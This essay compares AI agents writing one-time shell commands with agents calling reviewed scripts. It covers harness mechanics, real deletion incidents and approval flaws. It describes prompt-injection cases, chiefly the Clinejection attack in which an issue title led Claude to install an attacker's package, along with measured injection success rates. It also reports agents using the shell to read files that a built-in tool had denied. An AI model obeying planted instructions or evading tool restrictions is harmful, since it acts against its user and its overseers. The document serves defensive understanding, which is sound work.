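# Letting a language model run one-time shell commands, compared with running a vetted script

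## How a model's text becomes a running command

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Agents write and test software, administer servers and sort through people's files, largely by using shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. A one-time command is a shell command that the model writes for the task at hand and that runs once, without prior review or testing. The older alternative is a vetted script, a file of commands that people review and test in advance and then reuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have reached millions of users, and that a single session may run hundreds of file operations and shell commands with the user's own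 privileges. Anyone who installs such an agent has to decide how freely the model may write commands, even if only by accepting the defaults.

A small chore is enough to compare the two. Dana, a developer, is running out of disk space and asks an agent to remove build folders older than 30 days. A build folder holds the files that a compiler generates from source code, so an old one is usually no loss. The agent can compose a command on the spot:

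```
find ~/projects -type d -name build -mtime +30 -exec rm -rf {} +
```

Or it can call a script that Dana's colleagues reviewed some time ago:

```
clean-builds.sh 30
```

### The shell and the processes it starts

A shell is a program that reads a line of text, interprets it as commands and starts the programs they name. The Open Group (2024), the consortium behind the standard for Unix-like shells, calls it a "command language interpreter" and describes its work in seven steps. The shell reads its input, breaks it into words and operators, and parses these into commands. Next it expands the words, replacing abbreviations and variables with what they stand for. It sets up any redirection, such as sending a program's output to a file. Then it executes the program named by the first word, passing the remaining words as arguments. It usually waits for the program to finish and collects its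 exit status, a number that indicates success or failure.

In Dana's case, the expansion step turns `~/projects` into `/home/dana/projects`. The program is `find`, which searches folders. The shell passes everything after that word to `find` as arguments, and only `find` interprets `-mtime` and `-exec`.

Many characters have a special meaning to the shell. A semicolon ends one command and begins another, `|` feeds one program's output to the next, `>` writes output to a file, and `$(...)` runs a command and inserts its output into the line. The Open Group lists fifteen characters that a writer must quote for the shell to treat them literally, and fourteen more that sometimes need quoting. One string can therefore start several programs, and the programs may receive different words from those in the string. If the agent had written `-name build*` without quotation marks, the shell could have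 replaced the pattern with matching file names from the current folder before `find` started. The manual page *find(1)* warns about this problem.

Every running program is a process, and every process has the numeric ID of a user account. On Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to determine which files the process may read, change or delete. A new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*, and normally keeps them when it loads a different program. If Dana starts the agent from her own terminal, the agent's software starts the shell, the shell starts `find`, and `find` starts `rm`, the program that deletes files. They all run as Dana, so `rm` can delete anything she can, including the source code next to the build folders and the photographs in another directory. The kernel applies the same check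 whether Dana or a model wrote the command.

Some commands run with more or less access than the account that starts them. Set-user-ID programs such as `sudo` switch to another account's ID, which usually gives them more access. An administrator can also limit access by starting the shell under a weaker account or inside a sandbox, but many people do not set this up. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, published by the software-security foundation OWASP, warns that many developers let their agents act with full permissions and little oversight, and that without a sandbox, an attacker who gains influence over the agent also gains the developer's privileges.

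### From proposal to result

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for connecting its Claude models to the shell program bash, states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself." OpenAI engineers Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam likewise write in *From model to agent* (2026) that a model can only propose shell commands. A program called the harness receives the proposed commands, checks them and runs them.

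The harness first assembles a prompt containing Dana's request and descriptions of the tools available to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces the description of the shell tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It has a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and a few fields to fill in, mainly the command, the folder to run it in, and a time limit. The Codex prompt also specifies which folder the model is working in and which shell the user has.

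The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its input. Here the tool call names the shell tool and supplies the `find` line, which has not yet run on Dana's computer.

The harness may then check the command before running it. In the minimal implementation that Anthropic publishes for developers, the program writes the model's string straight into a running bash process, followed by a line that prints a unique marker so the program can tell where the output ends. Developers have to add separate code to validate the command.

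The shell now interprets the string and starts `find`. What a command does can depend on the commands before it. Anthropic's sample program keeps one bash process alive, so a change of folder or a new variable persists from one command to the next. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, runs each command in a separate process and drops variables between commands, but in the main session it keeps the current folder as long as that folder is within the project or another folder the user has added. The folder that `rm -rf build` deletes can therefore depend on an earlier command that changed the current folder.

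When the programs finish, the harness collects what they printed, including error messages, and appends it to the conversation. Long output is cut first, and by default Claude Code passes on roughly 30,000 characters from a command that succeeded and 10,000 from one that failed. The harness then queries the model again with the longer prompt. In Bolin's example, the model outputs `cat README.md`, a command that prints a file, and the file's text becomes part of the next prompt. Command output can also contain a stranger's words, and the model may follow them as instructions, a problem called prompt injection. Dana's command, `rm -rf`, prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model gets back an empty result and no list of what was deleted.

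The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of calls before it hands control back to the user. If a person spent ten seconds checking each one, the checks could take more than half an hour.

A control can act at three points on this route. A command filter examines the text before the shell receives it, and allows the command, refuses it or refers it to someone. An approval prompt shows the proposed action to a person, or to a second model in their place, and waits for a yes or no. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit the files, programs and network that the running processes can reach.

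### Built-in tools and the shell tool

Most harnesses offer the model other tools besides the shell. Claude Code has Read, Edit and Write for files, and Grep and Glob for searching. The model writes a shell command itself, but these tools run code written by the harness's developer. To change a file with Edit, the model supplies a piece of existing text and its replacement, and Anthropic's code makes the substitution. That code can block access to a path that the user has put off limits. It rejects the edit if the old text does not occur in the file exactly as given, or if it occurs more than once and the edit is not set to replace every occurrence. In many cases it also requires the model to read the file first.

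The shell tool can make the same change with `sed -i`, a standard editing command, but `sed` performs none of these checks. The harness only sends a command string and receives output. Between those two steps, the shell can start any program on the machine that the user's account may run, and each of those programs can start others.

Agents use the shell to get around restrictions on built-in tools without much prompting. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and 77 of them involved what they call the shell loophole. For instance, the harness denied a read through the built-in tool, and the agent then printed the same file with `cat`. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The reports do suggest that restricting the built-in tools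 isn't enough to restrict the agent. Claude Code extends its Read and Edit prohibitions to some shell commands, which helps only when the harness can recognise the command.

Dropping the shell tool would close the gap, but it would also limit what the model can do. Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, which rarely includes compiling a program or running its tests. Xu and colleagues present breadth as the shell tool's only advantage over OpenAI's earlier code interpreter. The interpreter ran only Python, while a model with a shell can also run Go or Java programs or start a web server. Some recent designs give the model a shell and little else.

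A control on the shell tool does not automatically cover other tools. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. External tools that a user adds through MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

### What the agent has to get right

The `find` line is simple for an experienced administrator. `-type d` restricts the search to folders (directories), `-name build` to those with that name, and `-mtime +30` to those last modified at least 31 days ago. `-exec` then runs `rm -rf` on the matches, which removes each folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The `{}` marks where the folder names go, and the `+` makes `find` pass many at a time.

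`find` counts age in whole periods of 24 hours and ignores fractions, so `+30` matches folders last modified at least 31 days ago, not all those "older than 30 days". That difference is harmless. A more serious problem is that a folder can count as old even when the files in it have just changed. The manual page *INODE(7)* states that a folder's modification time changes when someone creates or deletes a file in it. Rewriting an existing file doesn't change that time, as Baeldung, a site of programming tutorials, confirmed by adding a line to a file and comparing the folder's timestamp before and after. If Dana's compiler overwrote the files in a build folder this morning, the folder can still count as more than 30 days old, and the command will delete it.

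Small changes of wording also matter. An agent might use `find`'s own `-delete` action instead of `-exec rm -rf {} +`. This action can't remove a folder that still has something in it, so at the end of Dana's line it would produce error messages and free almost no space. `find` evaluates its arguments from left to right, and GNU, the free-software project that maintains the usual Linux version, warns that putting `-delete` first makes the program try to delete everything below the starting point, which here means all of `~/projects`. GNU suggests a trial run with `-print`, which only lists the matches.

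GNU's *Deleting Files*, a worked example about removing old files, goes through eight other forms of the command, which fail in different ways. One popular form pipes the list of names into the helper program `xargs`, which by default splits names at spaces. Given `/home/dana/projects/my app/build`, it would pass `rm` two names, `/home/dana/projects/my` and `app/build`, neither of which is the folder that `find` found. A model that writes the command from scratch may pick a different form each time.

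`clean-builds.sh` can contain much the same `find` command. Suppose the people who wrote it noticed the problem with folder times and made the script skip any build folder containing a file changed within the given number of days. They had to notice the problem only once, because the script's text stays the same from one run to the next. What this kind of review can guarantee is a separate question.

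### Three things people call running a script

People say that an agent "just runs a script" in three different situations. In the simplest, the script takes no input from the model. If `clean-builds.sh` always used 30 days and always searched Dana's projects, the model could choose only whether and when to start it. The outcome would still depend on what was on the disk when it ran.

The script in the example takes an argument, which the model also chooses. The shell passes the words after a script's name to the script as numbered parameters, so it replaces each `$1` in `clean-builds.sh` with 30. The model could instead write `clean-builds.sh 0`. No file has changed within the last zero days, so unless the script rejects 0, it would remove every build folder Dana has, including today's. A script that also accepted the folder to search would give the model much more control. The extreme case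 is `find` itself, a fixed program that people have used and tested for decades, whose `-exec` argument can run any command. Calling a well-tested program with arguments that the model chooses freely can therefore amount to running a one-time command.

In the remaining situation, the model runs a file it has just written. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude carries out a request in three commands: it installs a software library, writes a short Python program to a file called `fetch_joke.py`, and runs `python fetch_joke.py`. The last command looks like a call to an existing script, but Claude created the file one command earlier and nobody reviewed it, so it is a one-time command stored in a file. The person approving it can easily miss this because the dialog may show only the file's name. Zhong and colleagues describe the same difficulty with `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine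 installation, though approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

A file's name is therefore poor evidence that the model is running a vetted script. If the agent can write to `clean-builds.sh`, it can replace the text that Dana's colleagues approved without changing the name. Having a vetted script on the machine also doesn't confine the model to it. OpenAI's "skills", folders that bundle instructions with ready-made scripts, run through the same shell tool as other commands. A model that can call `clean-builds.sh` through that tool can also write its own `find` command, unless the harness prevents it.

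## What vetting a script establishes, and what it does not

Suppose Dana's colleagues have reviewed and tested `clean-builds.sh`, and the agent can run the script but not edit it. The script may still contain nearly the same `find` command that a model would write in a second or two. Any benefit from vetting then has to come from how people finalized the script and how little they left for the agent to decide.

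### Settling the text in advance

The colleagues finished the script before the agent read anything for today's task. If a README in one of Dana's projects includes an instruction for agents to clear out `~/projects/shop` as well, the model might follow it and add that folder to a one-time command, but it can't add the folder to `clean-builds.sh`. An outsider can at most influence whether the agent runs the script and what number it passes.

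The script's text is fixed, but which files it deletes depends on what is on the disk. If a downloaded project keeps hand-written files in a folder called `build`, the script would delete them after a month without changes. Selecting files for deletion by age is risky enough that Claude Code's automated reviewer, a second model that checks commands, blocks it by default in shared scratch folders such as `/tmp`, according to *Permission modes*. There the agent has to name the specific path to delete.

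The colleagues read the script when nobody was waiting for an answer, so they had time to look up how `find` counts days, ask why the draft relied on the folder's own date, and send it back for changes. Dana could do all this at an approval prompt too, but her task would be stalled while she did, and more prompts would follow.

People who vet a script also see the whole procedure on one page. An agent working step by step might write a list of old folders to `old.txt` with one command, check something else, and then pass `old.txt` to `rm -rf`. Someone who sees only the last command can't tell what it will delete. In a script, the line that makes the list is just above the line that uses it. Some harnesses are designed to provide similar context for one-time commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer treats commands joined with `&&` as one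 action, and if the agent writes a file and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the file's contents. By default it also blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` when the value of `VAR` doesn't appear in the part of the conversation it receives.

### Trial runs, versions and hashes

A trial run is the easiest way to find out what a deletion command would do. Agent Skills' *Using scripts*, a guide to writing scripts for agents, recommends a `--dry-run` option that previews the effects of a destructive script. An agent can also preview a one-time command by ending it with `-print`, but it then has to write a second command that deletes the folders, and it may make a mistake in the second one. A script can use the same lines to select folders for both the preview and the deletion, so the preview shows what those lines select. But the preview only reflects the disk at the time it is run, so it is weak evidence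 of what the script would delete several days later.

The colleagues probably keep the script in a version-control system such as Git, which records each change with its author and date. If the script starts deleting too much, they can see what changed and go back to the previous version. The harness may also log one-time commands, which would let them find the one that did the damage, but correcting that command doesn't correct the next one the model writes.

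Changing a script is itself risky. In December 2021, Kyoto University lost research data to a backup script that was supposed to delete log files older than 10 days, a job very close to Dana's. Its supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), had improved the script and renamed a variable to make it easier to read. According to HPE's letter of apology, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the company then released the new version by overwriting the file while the old version was still running. Bash reads a script piece by piece as it runs, so it started with the old text and continued with the new. The variable that should have held the log folder was now undefined, and `find` deleted files from the research storage instead.

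Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) puts the loss at about 77 terabytes and 34 million files from 14 research groups, four of which could not recover their files from backup. The deletions lasted 43 hours and affected files that had not changed since a cutoff exactly eleven days before the start, which fits the way `find` rounds `+10`. Both versions of the script may have looked fine to a reviewer, but the computer ran a mixture of the two that nobody had read. HPE could have avoided this by saving the new version as a separate file and then renaming it over the old one, because bash would have kept reading the old file to the end. The university went further, and its *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* (2022) reports that the faulty part was replaced with a method that deletes nothing, and that the backup now keeps files for about a week after users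 delete the originals.

A harness can use a hash to check that it has the approved version of a script. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a short string of digits and letters, and changing a single character in the file produces a different string. If the colleagues record the hash of the script they approved, the harness can compute the hash again before each run and start the script only if the two match. A matching hash confirms which text is about to run, but not whether it is any good. At Kyoto, a check at the start would have passed, because the file changed afterwards.

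### Limiting the arguments

The model still chooses the number of days. The script can restrict that choice with a few lines at the top:

```
days=$1
if ! [[ $days =~ ^[1-9][0-9]{0,2}$ ]] || (( days < 14 || days > 365 )); then
  echo "Give a whole number of days from 14 to 365." >&2
  exit 1
fi
```

The first test accepts only a whole number of up to three digits, and the second accepts only a number from 14 to 365. `clean-builds.sh 0` now ends with an error message instead of deleting today's builds. Agent Skills recommends more generally that a script should reject ambiguous input with a clear error and, where possible, accept only values from a fixed set.

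Leaving out the check can give the model back almost everything that the script took away. Suppose the colleagues had simply put the argument into Dana's original line:

```
find ~/projects -type d -name build -mtime +$1 -exec rm -rf {} +
```

This works when the argument is `30`. If the argument is `30 -o -name src`, the shell splits it at the spaces because `$1` is unquoted, and `find` receives four words where the colleagues expected one. Because `-o` means "or", the command now leaves the build folders alone and deletes everything named `src`, which is where programmers usually keep their source code. If the script had quotation marks around `"+$1"`, `find` would receive a single invalid value and stop with an error.

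The damage can be worse if the script builds a command from its argument and passes it to a second round of shell interpretation, for instance with `bash -c` or `eval`. The shell then parses the argument as code, so a semicolon in it starts a new command. An agent allowed to call only this script can then run any command. The order of the two tests above also matters. Bash evaluates text in a numerical comparison as an expression, which can contain a command, so the script has to check that `days` consists of digits before comparing it with 14. A reviewer who reads `clean-builds.sh` only to check whether it deletes the right folders will probably miss these problems.

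Type and range limits also don't catch a wrong value that falls within them. If Dana asked for 90 days and the model passes 30, the script will accept it.

### What half an hour of review buys

Suppose, for illustration, that the colleagues spend 30 minutes reviewing `clean-builds.sh` and agents then run it 200 times. The review time averages 9 seconds per run, but every run uses text that people reviewed for the full 30 minutes. If the agents instead write 200 different commands and people spread the same 30 minutes over them, each command gets only 9 seconds of review.

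Nine seconds is enough time for a reviewer to notice that a command contains `rm -rf`, but not to look up whether rewriting a file changes the date of its folder, which is what the `find` line got wrong.

The saving comes from repetition. If the script runs only twice, the review takes 15 minutes per run, and the colleagues could examine two one-time commands just as carefully in the same time. People also don't have to divide their attention equally. If 190 of the 200 commands only read files and ten delete something, a person could skip the 190 and spend three minutes on each deletion. But a person or a program first has to pick out the ten, and a filter that looks at the text can't always determine what a command will do.

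The reviewers also spent the 30 minutes on the script's text, not on the arguments chosen later. The lines that reject 0 apply some of the reviewers' scrutiny to every run. Anything those lines don't check goes unexamined unless someone reviews each call.

### Repeated risks

Suppose that each new command has an independent chance *p* of causing serious harm. The chance that one command is harmless is 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* commands in a row are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one harmful command is

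1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, and *n* = 5,000, this comes to about 39%. Nobody has measured *p* for Dana's agent, so the value used here only illustrates how a small risk adds up. An agent that runs 200 commands per task reaches 5,000 commands in only 25 tasks.

Repeated runs of one script aren't independent draws of this kind. If the review misses a serious fault in one script out of 10,000, and such a fault does harm on every run, the chance that Dana's script has one is 0.01%, whether she runs it once or 5,000 times. If the first run does no harm, the later runs won't either.

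The average number of harmful runs is the same in both cases. For the separate commands, it is 5,000 × 0.0001, or one half. For the script, there is a one in 10,000 chance that all 5,000 runs do harm, which also averages one half. So the script is safer only if someone notices the first harmful run and stops the rest. That seems likely when a script deletes too much on one developer's computer. But repetition increases the damage if a faulty script runs on a thousand computers in one night, or slowly damages files that people seldom open.

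Some faults appear only in certain circumstances. For example, the script may work except when a project keeps hand-written files in `build`. If each run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of involving such a project, the same formula would give the same 39% for the script. But after the first accident, the colleagues could add an exception that would protect all later runs.

A model's commands aren't fully independent either. If it gets folder dates wrong today, it may well get them wrong tomorrow. When errors cluster like this, the chance of at least one accident is below 39% for the same average *p*, but any accident is more likely to be one of several.

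### The Atlassian outage

On 5 April 2022, engineers at Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, ran a peer-reviewed script that deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. No AI agent was involved. Atlassian (2022) explains that it had built Insight, formerly a separate app, into one of its products and wanted to remove the old version wherever customers still had it. Its engineers used an existing script and process for such deletions. The script passed a list of IDs to an internal programming interface (API), which deleted whatever each ID stood for.

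The API deleted an app if it received an app ID and an entire site if it received a site ID, with no warning of the difference. A site contains all the products that a customer has licensed from Atlassian. The team that requested the deletion was supposed to supply app IDs, but because of a misunderstanding between the two teams, it supplied the IDs of the sites where the apps were.

The script then passed all of Atlassian's checks. Peer reviewers looked at which part of the API the script called and how, but not at what the IDs referred to. Engineers tested it in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trials, but the new IDs didn't exist there, so the test could not reveal that they were wrong. Next they ran the script on 30 real sites, and it removed the app from all 30 without side effects. The IDs for that run had been collected before the misunderstanding and were correct,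 but the following run used the new list.

The script worked through that list one site at a time, from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC. The first customer complained at 07:46. If the script kept an even pace, it had already deleted about 300 sites by then. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow. The company declared a major incident at 08:17, after the script finished, and traced the problem to the script at 08:53.

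The sites belonged to 775 customers, some of whom had no access to their products for up to 14 days. Many couldn't report the problem in the usual way, since the support form asked for the address of a site that no longer existed. Atlassian had backups and knew how to restore a single site, but it had never automated restoring hundreds of sites in a system that other customers were still using. Its first method took about 70 steps and would have needed three weeks for all the sites. A second method, which reused the old IDs, restored 771 of the sites. Atlassian reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data, though it first restored the databases of 57 customers from older copies.

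This script had a fixed text, an unhurried review, a test and a successful first run, as a vetted script should. All of these concerned the script, but the error was in the list. The 30 good sites were also weaker evidence than they must have seemed. Even if one site in ten were going to fail, 30 in a row would succeed about 4% of the time, and in any case those 30 IDs came from a different source than the next 883.

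To catch the wrong IDs, the script would have had to look up each one and stop unless it belonged to the Insight app. Checking their format would not have helped, because a site ID is also a valid ID. Whoever ran the script also had to choose the right mode. TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's chief technology officer as writing that the script could either mark data for deletion, which allowed recovery, or delete it permanently, and that it ran in the wrong mode and with the wrong IDs.

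Most of Atlassian's remedies limit what a deletion can do, whoever or whatever starts it. The company immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. In August 2022 it reported that fewer of its services could delete sites and products, and that November it announced that it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, so that customers could ask for it back. Such a delay would protect Dana equally well against a bad script and a bad one-time command. If `clean-builds.sh` moved old folders into a holding area and deleted them two weeks later, she could recover from most of the mistakes described here, although she would have to wait for the disk space.

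### Approving a name and approving contents

Atlassian's engineers at least ran the script they had reviewed, but an agent's user may not be able to count on the agent doing the same. An approval that names only the file, such as one for `python3 setup.py`, can still apply after the agent has edited the script.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can ask for permission before it runs commands, had this flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes how a caller could get approval for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and run the new contents under the old approval. The developers released a first fix on 7 March 2026, which tied an approval to the script's contents for shells and a few other interpreters. The next day they found that it didn't cover Bun and Deno, which run JavaScript, and they completed the fix on 9 March.

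According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval currently covers the exact arguments, the working folder and, if the command runs a script, one specific file. If that file changes after the approval but before the command starts, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one such file, it won't issue the approval. Users can give scheduled tasks a standing permission, but OpenClaw still asks for approval of commands that run a file someone could change. The documentation calls the binding of an approval to a file "best-effort", because interpreters can load code in ways that OpenClaw doesn't track.

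Checking one file is often not enough. Suppose `clean-builds.sh` loads `settings.sh`, which names the folder to search. If an agent changed that folder from `~/projects` to `~`, the script would search Dana's whole home directory, and the hash of `clean-builds.sh` would still match. The agent could also replace `find`. The shell looks for programs in a list of folders called PATH, and if the agent can put its own program named `find` in a folder listed before the real one's, the approved script will run the agent's program.

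*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) points out that an attacker who can change a file that the approved one relies on doesn't need to mislead the agent, because the agent can behave correctly and still start the wrong code. Among the defences it surveys, the closest to a solution is Zhu and Wang's design for agent skills, which ties permission to the skill and all its direct and indirect dependencies, and works out that set again when the skill runs. That set seems the right thing to approve, but it is hard to work out for shell scripts in general, since a script can construct the name of the next file while it is running.

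Changes made after approval cause only some of the problems with approvals. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories in which a product did something lasting that its user's approval or policy didn't cover. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a change to a script, PATH, a link between files, a configuration entry or a policy. In the other twelve, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, which required no such change. A hash would not have helped with most of these flaws, though the proportions are a rough guide at best because the advisories cover only flaws that someone found and a vendor fixed.

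Commands that developers type every day can have the same gap. `npm install` downloads the packages that a JavaScript project depends on, and the packages that those depend on. Until this year it also ran any installation scripts in those packages, so one command could run code by hundreds of strangers, and a new release of any package could change that code. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would no longer run these scripts unless the project allowed them. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) dates the release to 8 July. By default, a developer's approval of a package's scripts covers only the version the developer reviewed. A developer can also approve a package by name alone, which lets every future version run its scripts.

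Claude Code makes a similar distinction in auto mode, where an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. It suspends broad allow rules such as `Bash(python*)`, which would let the agent run any Python code without review, but keeps narrow ones such as `Bash(npm test)`. The narrow rule fixes the wording of the command, but `npm test` runs the project's tests, which the agent may have rewritten earlier in the session.

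## How outside text can choose the command

Before an agent proposes a command, it usually reads files, web pages and the output of earlier commands. Dana wrote little of this text, and some of it may come from strangers. A stranger can choose what runs on her computer by putting an instruction in the text, an attack called prompt injection. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the instruction is in material the agent retrieves rather than in what the user types.

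### One stream of text

The harness stores the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the results of commands as separate messages. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain that software joins these messages into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Special markers show where each message begins and what kind it is, but the markers are tokens too. Nothing in the model's architecture stops a command's output from steering the next action the way Dana's request does.

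In a shell script, the quotation marks around `"$1"` keep data separate from commands, but developers have no equivalent to put around a README that a model reads. They can train the model to prioritize the user's instructions over those in retrieved text, which makes injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

Suppose Dana has downloaded someone else's project into `~/projects/shop`. Its README includes a line telling AI assistants to run `date`, a harmless command that prints the current date and time, before doing anything else. Dana asks the agent to clear out old build folders, and the agent proposes `cat ~/projects/shop/README.md` to check whether `build` holds anything important. After the harness runs that command, the model's input contains both Dana's request and the stranger's line, so the model may propose `date` as its next command.

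The tool call doesn't record which sentence prompted it, so the harness can't distinguish this command from one that serves Dana's request. The same would be true if the line had named a command that deletes or uploads files.

A model that ignored every instruction in a file would be much less useful. The same README probably tells readers to run `npm install` and then `npm test`, and a developer who wants the project working expects the agent to run them. Because all the instructions in the file come from the same stranger, the model has to judge which ones serve the user's request, and an attacker can write one that appears to.

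### Where outside text comes in

| Channel | Who can write to it | How the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| READMEs and source files | The project's maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The agent opens the file |
| Issues, pull requests and comments | On a public GitHub project, usually anyone with an account | The harness puts the text in the prompt, or the agent fetches it |
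| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its visitors | The agent opens the page |
| Rule files | Whoever wrote the file that the developer copied | The harness loads the file as guidance for the agent |
| Command output and error messages | Whoever controls the program or service that replies | The harness appends the text after each command |

An issue is a bug report or request on GitHub, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. Outsiders can use either one to get text to the maintainers' agents, which may hold passwords or access tokens for the project. Rule files contain standing instructions for an agent, such as coding conventions, and developers often copy them from public collections.

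A person looking at the same page may not see the instruction. For example, GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of two million popular projects, for hidden text aimed at AI agents. Most of what they found was harmless, and two thirds of the cases outside READMEs were projects coordinating their own agents. They confirmed 47 attacks, including 43 in issues and pull requests, or about one per 3.3 million items searched outside READMEs.

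Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's workflow files. One of these nine, hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to expose an access token with its shell tool. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none. The search covered only hidden text, so it missed any attack in plain view.

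An attacker's instruction can be much more effective in one place than in another. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the same instruction in a static debugging file, a log, and the error message a service returned when the agent used it. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8.9% of trials with the file, 35.6% with the log and 93.3% with the error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. An agent normally has to act on an error message to finish its task, which may explain the difference.

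Commercial agents resisted more of these runtime attacks, but Codex still followed 61.3% of them and Claude Code followed 58.7%. General warnings in the prompt helped little. Explicit prohibitions worked better, but they also made the agents refuse legitimate work. The attacker in these tests controlled a service that the victim's software depended on, which is harder than posting an issue.

### What a fixed script changes

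Now suppose the agent's only permitted action is to call `clean-builds.sh` with a number from 14 to 365, and neither the agent nor an outsider can change the script or anything it loads. The stranger's README can still affect whether the script runs, how often, and with which number, as well as what the model tells Dana afterwards. But it can't get `date` to run, because the harness accepts no call that would start it.

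Dana can therefore work out the worst case in advance. The script accepts 352 numbers, and when given 14 it removes every folder it would remove for any of the others. A trial run with 14 would show her the most that a stranger could delete that day. If the agent has an unrestricted shell tool, the worst case is anything Dana's account can do.

This limit depends on how much the model can put in the script's arguments. If a script posts a comment and the model writes the text, an injected instruction can control what it writes, and the comment might include a password the agent has read. The script's output can also carry injected text. If `clean-builds.sh` prints the path of each folder it removes, whoever named those folders can put words into the model's next prompt. Those words can influence later calls to the script, but they can't add a command to the script.

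### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up a Claude agent to answer new issues in Cline's GitHub repository. Whenever anyone opened an issue, an automated job put its title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude tools that included the shell.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes testing this setup on a copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that led Claude, in every attempt, to install a package he controlled. The command was an ordinary `npm install`, but npm then ran the package's installation script, which Claude had no chance to inspect.

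The job that ran Claude had few permissions. It could read the repository and write to issues, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who could run commands in the first job could replace files in the cache and wait for the second job to load them. The attacker's code would then have access to the tokens Cline used for publishing, which also worked for regular releases. An issue title could therefore lead to a malicious update on the computers of Cline's users.

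Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the developers removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing the tokens. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working tokens. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. But it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

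On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous release was an added script that installed OpenClaw, the agent with the approval flaw described earlier. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later and reported that it had contained no malicious code, though the token would have let the attacker publish some.

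The account of how the attacker obtained the token is partly inferred. Khan had noticed signs of tampering in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January, and he considers the issue-answering agent the most obvious way in, though he is not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan published his report and used the same weakness.

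Khan advised Cline to take the shell and file-writing tools away from the agent, since it needed only to read files and make a few calls to GitHub. If the agent could only have called a script that applied one label from a fixed list, the same kind of title might have made it mislabel an issue, but couldn't have made it install a package.

### How often injection works

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements of injected shell commands. The researchers wrote 314 instructions based on 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account, and put them into rule files. They opened real projects in two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. Both editors ran commands without asking for approval. A test counted as a success if the agent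 ran a command that matched the attacker's purpose, even if it didn't complete the attack. In a sample checked by hand, about 90% of the successes had run in full.

In Cursor's automatic mode, which selects the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. When the team compared editors and models on one of the projects, success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic mode. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, the standard wording around the instruction succeeded 15 times, while one stripped-down version succeeded once and another never did.

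Liu and colleagues also asked the agent to put the commands into a Python file instead of running them. In 277 of 314 tests, the file contained the attacker's commands. A developer who later ran the program would run those commands too, without seeing a request to approve shell use.

These results are for models from 2025, and the tests favoured the attacker by using a rule file, which is supposed to contain instructions. Each test also used a fixed text, but an attacker can have a program search for wording that works. Hofer and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat accounts, with 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In the first method, another language model wrote an injection and revised it based on the target model's response. The second method changed individual tokens and required access to the target model's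 internals.

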